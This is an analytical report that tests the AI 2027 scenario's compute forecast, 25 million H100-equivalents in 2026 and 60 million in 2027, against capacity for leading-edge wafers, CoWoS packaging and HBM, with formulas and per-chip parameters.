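# Checking the AI 2027 compute forecast against chip, packaging and memory capacity

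## What the forecast claims and how an AI chip is made

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop up to the arrival of systems far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027, and splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. Supplements on separate questions give the numbers behind the story. Dean wrote the supplement on computing power. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, he specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips.

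In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He expects the leading developer, the AI company with the most computing power in use, to run 15 to 20 million of those, up from roughly 500,000 when he wrote. He labels his sections on chip production and on who gets the chips "Uncertain but informed". Both draw on public information, though he calls the information on who gets the chips limited. In a footnote, he calls the projection for a single leading company relatively uncertain and suggests reading it as a figure for the top one to three companies.

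### H100-equivalents, stock and output

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Nvidia's H100 was the standard accelerator in 2023 and 2024, and one H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100. Dean measures computing power by total processing performance, which also appears in US export rules. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000, close to the 15,800 that Dean uses. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, is 2.5 times as fast, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. At that rate, 100 million H100e would be 40 million B200s. If Rubin, the generation after that, is six times as fast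 as the H100, as Dean projects, the same total would take fewer than 17 million chips.

Part of this gain comes from using more silicon. The B200 has 2.5 times the H100's computing power but twice its chip area, so its performance density, the computing power per unit of area, is only 1.25 times the H100's. Factories produce chip area, so converting a forecast in H100e into factory output requires assuming a performance density.

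The unit also leaves out memory. Dean considers processing performance most relevant to training and a good proxy for running models, but he uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, to estimate how fast AI systems could run in 2027. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, also uses H100-equivalents as the default measure in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Most of the outside estimates of chip components below come from Epoch AI.

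The 100 million H100e is a stock, meaning all the AI computing power in existence at the end of 2027. Factories add to that stock each year, and Dean forecasts that they will add 60 million H100e in 2027 alone, more than half of the total. If they add a steady 5 million a month, a three-month delay would leave the stock at about 85 million at the end of 2027 (arithmetic).

### From wafer to finished accelerator

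Manufacture begins with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. In a fabrication plant, machines build up layers of transistors and wiring on the disc, repeating one rectangular pattern over the whole surface. "Leading-edge" here means wafers that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC processes at its 5 nm class or finer. The figures in nanometres are names for process generations. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are both made in the 5 nm class, and Dean expects Rubin to use 3 nm.

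Each rectangle on the wafer becomes a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The B200 has two, which Epoch AI estimates at about 800 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 62 dies of that size, according to a standard approximation that allows for the unusable outer few millimetres and the space lost fitting rectangles into a circle. Dividing the wafer's full area of about 70,700 mm² by the area of a die would give 88.

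Some of the 62 will not work. The share that passes testing is called the yield, and it is lower for large dies because each has more area where a defect can occur. For the B200's dies, Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40 and 70 percent, with 60 percent most likely. At 60 percent, the wafer supplies 37 working dies, enough for 18 B200s. Dean, in a footnote, counts only about 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer. The H100's die is also a little over 800 mm², so his figure implies a yield of roughly 45 percent (arithmetic). Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes the actual yield, and the number of wafers needed for the forecast is inversely proportional to it.

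Memory comes from other factories. An accelerator works through data faster than ordinary memory chips can deliver it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the logic dies. An HBM stack is made of dies of DRAM, the kind of memory ordinary computers use. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes stacks of 8 or 12 DRAM layers on a logic base die, and Dean expects a move to 16. Vertical connections through the silicon link the layers. According to SemiAnalysis, the tools for making those connections are the main obstacle to converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. The B200 has 192 GB in eight stacks of eight DRAM layers, so each stack holds 24 GB and each layer 3 GB. A million B200s need eight million stacks, plus replacements for any ruined in later steps.

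TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks using its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) method. It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. The B200 uses a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges make the densest links.

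Interposers also come from 300 mm wafers, so CoWoS wafers are often confused with leading-edge logic wafers, although the two are different products from different production lines. The relevant measure for packaging is packages per wafer, the number of finished accelerators that one CoWoS wafer yields. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a footprint of 11 by 11 mm for a memory stack. Two 800 mm² dies and eight such stacks cover 2,568 mm². Dividing the wafer's area by this figure gives at most 27 packages, and the number is lower in practice because of gaps between packages and the wafer's round edge. For a package half that size, the maximum would be 55. Bigger accelerators therefore use up packaging capacity faster than a count of chips suggests.

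Packaging has a yield too, and failures at this stage cost more because the working dies and memory stacks inside a failed package are also lost. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older CoWoS-S process at 95 to 99 percent and, in its B200 estimate, that of CoWoS-L at 65 to 95 percent. At 80 percent, the wafer above gives 14 B200s instead of 18. Most of the money lost is in the memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM at about $2,900 per accelerator and the two logic dies together at about $900, with failed packages adding roughly $1,000.

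The packaged accelerator still needs a board, power parts, a server and final testing. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung for wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory; CoWoS for packaging; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembling and testing the final products. This is a company statement and gives no quantities.

Capacity is usually measured in wafers per month, the number a production line can process in a month. Analysts mostly quote the figure for the end of the year, when an expanding line is at its largest. Outside estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve gives 840,000 wafers for 2025. If the line grew steadily through the year, however, it averaged about 54,000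 wafers per month and processed about 645,000 in total, so using the year-end rate overstates 2025 output by about 30 percent. The lower total is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers that year, or about 59 percent of supply.

### Why one shortage holds up the whole chip

An accelerator needs logic dies, packaging and memory, so the input that covers the fewest accelerators limits how many can be made. If the world has logic dies for 10 million accelerators in some year, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, it can finish only 6 million. The three inputs therefore need separate estimates. Very few firms supply each one. The table combines Dean's market share figures from April 2025 with Epoch AI's estimates of how much of each input the four big US accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025, and how long before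 a chip's sale they use it.

| Input | Main suppliers | Used by the four designers, 2025 | Time before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | about 10% | about 10 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | about 87% | about 8 weeks |
| HBM | SK Hynix (about 60%), Samsung, Micron | about 90% | about 8 weeks |

All of these are outside estimates that vary with the method. In a second calculation with a different time window, Epoch AI finds that the four designers took over 90 percent of both packaging and memory and about 12 percent of logic, and it places logic die production 16 weeks before shipment. In both calculations, AI chips use nearly all the packaging and memory of the types they need, but they share leading-edge wafers with phones, computers and networking equipment.

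Because of that contrast, a chip designer who wants more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker for existing capacity, but one who wants more CoWoS or HBM has hardly anyone to outbid and has to wait for new production lines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest input from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the constraint during 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other new chips move to 3 nm. Dean had named packaging and memory as the bottlenecks through 2027 and did not expect wafers to slow growth until afterwards.

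The limits are somewhat flexible. Companies hold stocks, and Epoch AI infers that part of the $3.8 billion of raw materials on Nvidia's books in January 2026 was HBM bought ahead of need. Designers can also change how much memory goes with each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB and the B200 has 192 GB, so the memory in two B300s would equip three B200s. A year's output in H100e therefore depends on the product mix (each accelerator's share of output) as well as on the size of the factories.

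The time lags matter most at the end of the forecast period. Based on the lags in the table, TSMC has to finish a chip's logic wafer by about late October 2027 and start packaging the chip by early November for it to reach its buyer by 31 December, so capacity that opens in the last weeks of 2027 adds nothing to that year's stock.

### What capacity plans can and cannot settle

Some evidence about chip production does not depend on anyone's view of AI. TSMC and the three memory makers tell investors about their spending, their expansion plans and the supply they have already sold. This capacity guidance needs to be kept separate from analysts' estimates for the same factories. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the comparison relies largely on outside estimates for that input. If the combined plans fall well short of the wafers, packages and memory stacks that 60 million H100e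 require, the forecast's date cannot be met, however much customers are willing to pay. The plans can also indicate how late the total would arrive.

A favourable result would prove less, because the chips also need buyers and electricity. Dean forecasts that AI data centres will draw about 60 gigawatts worldwide and cost $1 trillion in 2027. The production forecast also depends partly on the scenario. Dean describes it as relatively independent, but he raises the average performance density for 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mainly because he expects AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips. On his figures, that adjustment adds about 5 million H100e to the year's output (arithmetic).

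The chips could arrive on schedule and the capabilities years later, or the other way round, so counting wafers cannot settle whether AI systems would do what the scenario describes. Dean says that his later sections, on how a company would use its computing power, depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress in AI. A newer forecast from the same group, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), models when AI will automate coding. It sets the threshold from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers, and revenue, and includes computing power as one input to the model. The 2027 date was never firm. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that it had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli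 Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between plausibility and the amount of detail they wanted. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, and in it superintelligence would have come in 2030 had governments not stepped in.

This report converts the forecast's yearly output into leading-edge wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM stacks, using a chosen product mix. It then runs the same conversion on chips that companies have already shipped to see whether the totals are sensible. Next, it goes through the capacity plans for each input and works out how much of that input the leading developer's 15 to 20 million H100e would take. Finally, it compares the three limits for 2026 and 2027 and takes the lowest in each year.

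## Taking the testable numbers out of the forecast

Dean gets 60 million H100e for 2027 by multiplying the chip area produced in a year by its average performance density. He counts area in H100-sized dies, so a B200, with twice the H100's silicon, counts as two. The table gives his figures, and the rows marked "arithmetic" are calculated from the others.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
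| Chip area, million H100-sized dies (forecast) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance density, H100 = 1 (forecast) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area × density, million H100e (arithmetic) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 26.2 | 60.0 |
| Output, million H100e (forecast) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end, million H100e (forecast) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Retired in the year, million H100e (arithmetic) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

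In 2025, for example, 9 million dies at 1.22 times the H100's density come to 10.98 million H100e, which Dean rounds to 11 million. The product differs from his output figure only in 2026, by about 5 percent. Rounding can explain that difference, since 15.5 million dies, which would round up to 16 million, give 25.4 million H100e.

From 2024 to 2027, area grows by a factor of about 1.65 a year. Density grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, a historical trend that Dean takes from Epoch AI, with an extra increase in 2027. Output therefore grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in each year from 2025. An Epoch AI data insight published in October 2026 reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, which works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year, so Dean's growth rate is not excessive.

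His starting level is less secure. For 2023, Dean counts 1.2 million H100e from Nvidia, of which only 650,000 were actual H100s, and takes this to be 60 percent of the market. For 2024, he infers about 3 million Nvidia H100e from a report on the company's ten largest buyers, and adds an estimated 2 million from Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and Microsoft. He applies his growth rates to that total of 5 million to get the later years. If the true figure for 2024 was 6 million, the same growth rates would give 72 million in 2027.

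### Why the test uses yearly output

The figures to test are the 25 million H100e for 2026 and the 60 million for 2027, because factory capacity limits only production in a given period. The stock of 100 million H100e includes chips from several years, with different densities, and its size depends on how many old chips their owners have switched off.

Dividing the stock by the 2027 density is a common mistake. It gives about 42 million dies, two thirds more than the 25 million that Dean expects factories to make that year. Testing the stock instead of 2027 output also makes a shortfall look smaller. If 2027 output were 30 percent below forecast, at 42 million H100e, the stock would be only 18 percent below forecast, at 82 million H100e.

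Testing the forecast also requires matching a year's chips to the right months of factory production. Epoch AI assigns each chip's components to the quarter in which manufacturers probably used them, after adjusting for production lags, inventories and chips that export controls left unsold. For logic wafers, the year of production that supplies 2027's chips therefore begins around late October 2026.

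Comparing the forecast with shipment data requires checking how each defines an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses peak 8-bit operations per second, whereas Dean uses total processing performance. The two counts agree for a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but can differ for other chips.

### The missing retirements in 2027

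The stock at the end of a year is the previous year's stock plus the year's output, minus the chips that owners retire. Dean assumes in his footnotes that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023 and that chips last roughly four years. Subtracting his year-end stock from the previous stock plus output gives retirements of 0.5 million H100e in 2024, 1.5 million in 2025, 3 million in 2026 and none in 2027.

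This pattern does not fit a four-year life. By the end of 2026, owners would have retired 5 million H100e, more than the 4 million that existed at the end of 2023, so at least 1 million of them would have been less than three years old when retired. Owners would then retire none in 2027, although the 2 million H100e from 2023 reach four years old that year.

Rounding may explain part of it. With a strict four-year life, the stock at the end of 2026 would be everything made from 2023 to 2026, or 43 million H100e, and Dean has 40 million. The stock at the end of 2027 would be everything made from 2024 to 2027, or 101 million. But his electricity figures suggest that he also left out retirements in 2027. He has AI data centres drawing 29 GW in 2026, and 60 million new H100e at his 550 watts each add 33 GW. That makes 62 GW, exactly his total for 2027, with nothing subtracted for old chips. In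 2025 and 2026, the previous year's power plus the power for new chips exceeds his total by 2 to 4 GW, about what the retired chips would have drawn.

Owners may well keep old chips running while computing power is scarce. Retiring the 2023 chips on schedule would lower the 2027 stock from 100 million to 98 million H100e but leave the output figure unchanged, so the assumption of zero retirements hardly matters for a test of factory capacity.

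### Dean's reasoning about supply

Dean expects packaging and memory to limit growth in chip area to about 1.65 times a year. For packaging, he starts from reports that TSMC expanded its capacity 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024. TSMC expected AI demand to grow by 50 percent a year and had announced plans to expand packaging by 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean thinks TSMC will beat those plans and double its raw capacity each year. He then divides by 1.2 for manufacturing difficulty, which covers lower yields and the work of converting production lines to new kinds of package. The result is 1.67, which he gives as 1.65.

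He treats memory the same way. Makers reportedly expanded HBM production 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6-fold. Dean assumes a twofold increase in raw production and divides it by 1.2, this time because stacks are getting taller.

Dean's final 1.65 is close to the companies' 1.6, but his figure includes the loss to difficulty, while TSMC's 1.6 describes raw capacity before that loss. His forecast therefore assumes faster expansion than TSMC has announced. If TSMC expanded only as fast as it had announced and the difficulty was as great as Dean supposes, chip area would grow by a factor of 1.33 a year and reach 13 million dies in 2027. At his density, output would be about 31 million H100e, roughly half the forecast (arithmetic).

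The forecast therefore needs manufacturers to considerably exceed their early 2025 plans. Raw packaging and memory capacity must double three times, reaching eight times the 2024 level in 2027. This is the growth to compare with later capacity guidance, because the companies' wafer figures do not include Dean's allowance for difficulty. Comparing guidance with 1.65 would make the forecast look easier to meet than it is.

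The allowance for memory may also be too small. In a separate table on memory bandwidth, Dean lists a Rubin Ultra chip for 2027 with 12 stacks of 16 layers, or 192 layers of DRAM, compared with 64 in the B200. If Rubin Ultra has a logic area of 2.4 H100-sized dies, the figure he uses for Rubin, the memory layers per die would rise 2.5 times, from 32 to 80. Dividing by 1.2 in each of three years allows for an increase of only 1.7 times. The comparison is rough, since Dean does not say whether his growth rates refer to DRAM wafers, stacks or gigabytes, and he may not have meant Ultra to be the typical chip of 2027.

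### The 40 percent claim about wafers

Dean expects that wafers will not limit AI chips before 2028, and that growth in chip area will then slow to about 1.25 times a year. He bases the first claim on a rough count of TSMC's output. From TSMC's revenue and prices, he estimates that it made 2.5 million wafers in its 5 nm and 3 nm classes in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized dies at 28 working dies per wafer. He counts 2 million AI dies that year, or about 3 percent of that capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity, he writes, AI chips would use no more than about 40 percent of it by 2027.

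The arithmetic is slightly off, because doubling 3 percent four times between 2023 and 2027 gives 48 percent. The starting point is also doubtful, because Dean's production table has 3 million dies in 2023, not 2 million. Only the larger number fits his output of 2 million H100e, since 2 million dies at a density of 0.66 would make 1.3 million. Starting from 3 million dies raises the 2023 share to 4.3 percent and the 2027 share to 69 percent.

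| Assumption about AI chips (all shares are arithmetic) | Share in 2027, no new wafer capacity | Share in 2027, capacity growing 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% in 2023, doubling every year | 48% | 27% |
| 4.3% in 2023, doubling every year | 69% | 39% |
| 25 million dies in 2027, as forecast | 36% | 20% |

The 15 percent is Dean's own rate for TSMC's expansion. His forecast of 25 million dies does not require production to double every year, so the bottom row describes it, and the 40 percent holds there. A diagram on AI 2027's *Research* page gives similar growth. In it, wafer production multiplies by 1.1 each year and AI's share of it by 1.5, for a combined 1.65, the same as for packaging and memory.

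None of these shares reaches 100 percent, so the slips do not overturn Dean's conclusion. Its weakness is that it treats every wafer as available to AI chips, even those ordered by other customers, and combines the 5 nm and 3 nm classes although Rubin needs 3 nm. Dean cited reports that these lines sometimes ran at only 70 percent of capacity, but Epoch AI lists logic wafers among the three main bottlenecks and says all three have been in tight supply since 2023.

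### How much depends on Rubin

Dean's density for 2027 comes almost entirely from one product that Nvidia had not yet released when he wrote. He projects that Rubin will have 6 times the H100's computing power on 2.4 times its die area, so its computing power per unit of area is 2.5 times as high. He gets that area by multiplying the area of the B200's two dies by 1.2.

His explanation of the gain implies slightly less than 6. He expects Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200, and attributes this to a factor of 1.2 from the larger area, 1.7 from the move to 3 nm and 1.1 from other improvements. Those factors multiply to 2.24, which would make Rubin worth 5.6 H100e and give it a density of 2.3, slightly below the average that Dean needs for all chips made in 2027.

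That average of 2.4 also requires 92 percent of the chip area made in 2027 to be Rubin, if the rest has the B200's density of 1.25. With an even split between the two generations, 25 million dies would supply about 47 million H100e. Making 60 million H100e at that mix would take 32 million dies, so a slow changeover increases demand for every component.

By the same calculation, the 2026 density of 1.64 requires about 31 percent of that year's chip area to be Rubin, yet Dean expects Rubin to enter mass production only late that year. Commenting online as romeo, he agreed with a reader that models would start training on it in early 2027. If all 16 million dies made in 2026 had the B200's density, output would be 20 million H100e instead of 25 million. Dean drew a smooth trend through product generations that arrive in jumps, and he assumed that Nvidia's chips are representative of other companies'.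 Denser chips from Google or Amazon could fill some of the gap.

Dean's late rise in density, from 2.2 to 2.4 H100e per H100-sized die, depends mostly on a wave of specialised inference chips, which are designed to run models rather than train them. But his own specification for such a chip has 100 H100e on 60 H100-sized dies, a density of only 1.67, because the design favours memory bandwidth. Making more of these chips would lower the average density in processing performance rather than raise it. A tester can keep 2.4 as Dean's figure but should also try 2.2.

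### Three figures for the leading developer

Dean forecasts that the leading developer will use 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 percent of the world's stock. Most of these chips would belong to other companies. In his example, OpenAI's share of use rises from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent, largely on chips it rents from Microsoft and others.

He expects the company to own only about 6 percent of the world's AI computing power, or 6 million H100e (arithmetic). It would begin building its own data centres in late 2026 and spend about $90 billion on them, which comes to $15,000 per H100e, his cost estimate for 2027. The actual gap between use and ownership was even wider when he wrote. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Counting only the chips a developer buys would therefore miss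 most of the chips it uses.

Dean's table of computing budgets gives 15 million H100e as the company's average in use over the last quarter of 2027, while the stock is still growing. This figure is easy to mistake for the low end of the year-end range. For his last training run, from August to December, he has the company using 18 percent of a world stock of 80 million, or 14.4 million H100e, which is close to that average. The four quarterly averages for 2027 are 7, 9, 12 and 15 million, so the average for the whole year is about 10.8 million. Using 15 million for the full year would overstate the company's computing by about 40 percent.

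The table has the leader using an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of fewer than 4 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of that year, with Anthropic probably above 1 million. So the starting scale was plausible, and the contested part is the growth to 15 million or more in two years.

These shares are less precise than the production figures. Dean forecasts that xAI will own 9 percent of the world's computing power in 2027 and use all of it, but gives its share of use as 12 percent. The leading company is also unspecified. Writing about revenue, romeo explained that OpenBrain stands for roughly the highest value among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. Whichever company leads, the end-of-2027 range is for its stock of computing power in use, which factories would have supplied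 over several years.

### Later information about the forecast

Dean says in a footnote that Nvidia announced more details of Rubin in 2025 and that he had not yet included them. In his online comments, he added that he wrote the forecast before he knew of the plans for Rubin Ultra. A tester therefore has to replace the Rubin chip in his forecast with the chips Nvidia has since described and check whether the 2.4 figure still holds.

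His full model is a linked spreadsheet that runs past 2027. Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) drew on it for their scenario *Europe 2031* and cite a projection of 435 GW of AI computing worldwide by 2030, seven times Dean's figure for 2027. They expect slower growth, and report that the AI Futures Project does too in forthcoming work. Their main reason is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. They expect annual growth to fall from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031, and put the world total in that year at about 370 GW.

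They also put AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Dean's figure for 2025 is 15 GW, but the two may not cover the same equipment. Lifland and colleagues judged in August 2026 that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in AI 2027, but that estimate covers the whole scenario and cannot be used as a count of chips.

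## Converting H100-equivalents into wafers, packages and memory stacks

The first step in converting Dean's 25 million H100e for 2026 and 60 million for 2027 into factory output is to divide them by an accelerator's rating, the number of H100s that match its computing power. This gives the number of accelerators, which determines how many leading-edge wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM stacks the factories have to supply.

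### The formulas

Epoch AI uses a separate formula for each input to calculate the components in a batch of chips. The logic and packaging formulas below are unchanged, but the memory formula has been adapted to count stacks instead of dollars. "Units" are finished, working accelerators.

- Logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
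- HBM stacks = units × stacks per chip ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes its logic dies and memory stacks. Die yield matters only for logic wafers. The memory formula counts stacks that have already passed the memory maker's tests, so the maker's own losses are counted only in the conversion from stacks to DRAM wafers.

For an accelerator with two logic dies, "dies per wafer" has to mean pairs. A wafer with room for 62 dies of 800 mm² has room for the dies of 31 B200s. The 62 comes from the standard approximation, in which A is the area of one die in square millimetres:

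Dies per wafer ≈ 67,900 ÷ A − 924 ÷ √(2A)

The wafer has about 67,900 mm² of usable area, excluding the outer 3 mm, and the second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. An 800 mm² die gives 85 − 23 = 62 dies per wafer, and the H100's 814 mm² die gives 61.

This approximation works poorly for interposers, which are several times larger than a die, so it is better to lay out rectangles and count them. Epoch AI arranges each accelerator's dies and stacks, estimates the interposer's dimensions and counts how many fit on a wafer. The counts here use the same method and assume logic dies of 25 by 32 mm, memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm and an extra 3 mm in each direction for gaps and edges. A B200 has two dies one above the other and four stacks down each side, so it needs 53 by 57 mm, and 17 such rectangles fit on a wafer in straight rows. Adding one more millimetre in each direction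 reduces the count to 16. The H100's interposer comes to about 36 by 51 mm, and 28 fit on a wafer.

Epoch AI counts memory in dollars because it compares the result with the size of the HBM market, about $35 billion in 2025. Dollars work badly for a test of factory capacity, since the same money can buy very different amounts of memory. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so $35 billion would buy 1.75 to 3.5 billion gigabytes, and a price rise would look like extra output. Counting stacks avoids this problem because a stack is a physical part that has to go into each package. But stacks differ in size. The H100's hold 16 GB each and the B300's hold 36 GB, so a count of stacks also needs the number of DRAM layers in each.

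### The area route and the product route

The formulas require a choice of chips, and Dean's production forecast gives only chip area and average density. There are two ways around this.

The area route uses the forecast's own terms. It converts H100e into H100-sized dies by dividing by the performance density, then divides by the number of working dies per wafer. At Dean's 2027 density of 2.4, one million H100e need 417,000 H100-sized dies. A wafer holds 61 of them, and about 29 end up in working accelerators after a die yield of 60 percent and a packaging yield of 80 percent. One million H100e therefore need about 14,200 wafers. Dean's figure of 28 working chips per wafer gives 14,900. Because 28 is so close to 29, his figure may already include packaging losses, so applying a packaging yield to it could count them twice.

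The product route starts from real chips. It divides the H100e by a chip's rating to get the number of units, then applies the formulas to that number. This takes more data, but it is the only way to get packages and stacks, because the number of each for a given chip area varies between products. The H100 has five stacks for its one die, the B200 has four per die of about the same size, and the B300 has 50% more DRAM layers than the B200 on the same silicon.

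The area route is better for checking Dean's claim that AI chips would use no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's wafers. It also suits years for which no company has described its products, and designers such as Google and Amazon that say little about their die sizes. The product route is better for packaging and memory in 2026 and 2027, since the chips are now known.

Running both the area route and the product route for logic wafers is a useful check on the assumed density. With the B300's density of 1.25, the area route gives 27,300 wafers per million H100e, and the product route gives 26,900. The small difference comes from rounding the die size, whereas a large one would mean that the assumed density does not match the chips.

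When a year's output mixes several products, each product's share has to be its share of total H100e. If half the H100e come from B300s and half from a chip rated at 4 H100e, the need for each input per million H100e is the average of the two chips' needs. If each chip made up half the units instead, the faster one would supply 62 percent of the computing power.

### Parameters for each chip

In the table, V marks a vendor's specification or a value that follows directly from one, E marks an outside estimate or press report, and A marks arithmetic or an assumption. A dash marks a value that the examples below do not use. "8 × 12" means eight stacks of 12 DRAM layers each.

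| Accelerator | H100e rating | Compute silicon and process | Packages per CoWoS wafer | Packaging yield | HBM stacks × layers | HBM per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 814 mm² V, 5 nm class V | 28 A | 97% E | 5 × 8 E | 80 GB V |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 V | 2 × 800 mm² E, 5 nm class V | 17 A | 80% E | 8 × 8 V | 192 GB V |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 V | 2 × 800 mm² E, 5 nm class V | 17 A | 80% E | 8 × 12 A | 288 GB V |
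| Nvidia Rubin | 8.8 (8-bit) V, 4.0 (16-bit) V | 2 × 800 mm² E, 3 nm class E | 12 A | 80% A | 8 × 12 A | 288 GB V |
| Rubin Ultra, as announced | 17.5 (8-bit) A | 4 × 800 mm² V, 3 nm class E | 5 A | – | 16 × 16 A | 1 TB V |
| Rubin Ultra, as reported in 2026 | about 8.8 (8-bit) E | 2 × 800 mm² E, 3 nm class E | 12 A | 80% A | 8 × 8 E | 192 or 256 GB E |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 (8-bit) E | – | 17 A | 97% E | 8 × 8 A | 192 GB V |
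| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 E | – | 28 A | 97% E | 4 × 8 A | 96 GB E |
| AMD MI455X | – | – | – | – | 12 × 12 A | 432 GB V |

The packaging yields are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for CoWoS-S (97 percent) and CoWoS-L (80 percent). Google, Amazon and AMD used CoWoS-S for the chips that Epoch AI covers. Epoch AI reports that a mask change fixed the early problems with CoWoS-L by late 2024 and that yields kept improving through 2025, so 80 percent may be too low for 2027. The die yield is 60 percent throughout, Epoch AI's most likely value for the B200. Epoch AI's range for advanced processes in general is 50 to 85 percent, with large dies at the lower end. Using 60 percent for Rubin is an assumption, because its dies come from a newer process.

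The TPU and Trainium rows are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates the TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100e, and You and colleagues give Trainium2 about 66 percent of the H100's speed. The table uses the B200's packages per wafer for the TPU v7 and the H100's for Trainium2, because the chips in each pair have similar speed and memory. Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025, so using Trainium2 for 2027 would probably overstate the components needed per H100e.

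AMD's MI455X matters mainly for its memory. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* lists it with 432 GB, 50% more than Rubin, which would take 12 stacks if each holds 36 GB, as Rubin's do. A larger AMD share of output would therefore raise the average number of stacks per accelerator.

### The Rubin that shipped

Rubin was the least certain part of Dean's density forecast, and it is now in production. NVIDIA rates it at 4 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, where one petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. The H100 reaches about 1 and 2 petaflops, so Rubin is worth 4.0 H100e on 16-bit numbers and 8.8 on 8-bit numbers. The B200 is worth the same number of H100e in both formats because, like the H100, it runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Rubin runs more than four times as fast.

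Dean had projected 6 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so the shipped chip is a third slower by that measure. It also has less compute silicon than the 2.4 H100-sized dies he assumed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* describes two dies at the reticle limit, the largest rectangle a lithography machine can print in one exposure (26 by 33 mm). The B200's dies were already close to that limit, so Rubin's compute silicon is still about two H100-sized dies.

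Dean did foresee the move to a 3 nm process, which let Nvidia fit more transistors into the same area. Rubin has about 62 percent more transistors than Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Between Blackwell and Rubin, 16-bit speed rose by almost the same proportion, from 2.5 to 4 petaflops, while 8-bit speed rose by a factor of 3.5. Nvidia seems to have designed Rubin around short number formats.

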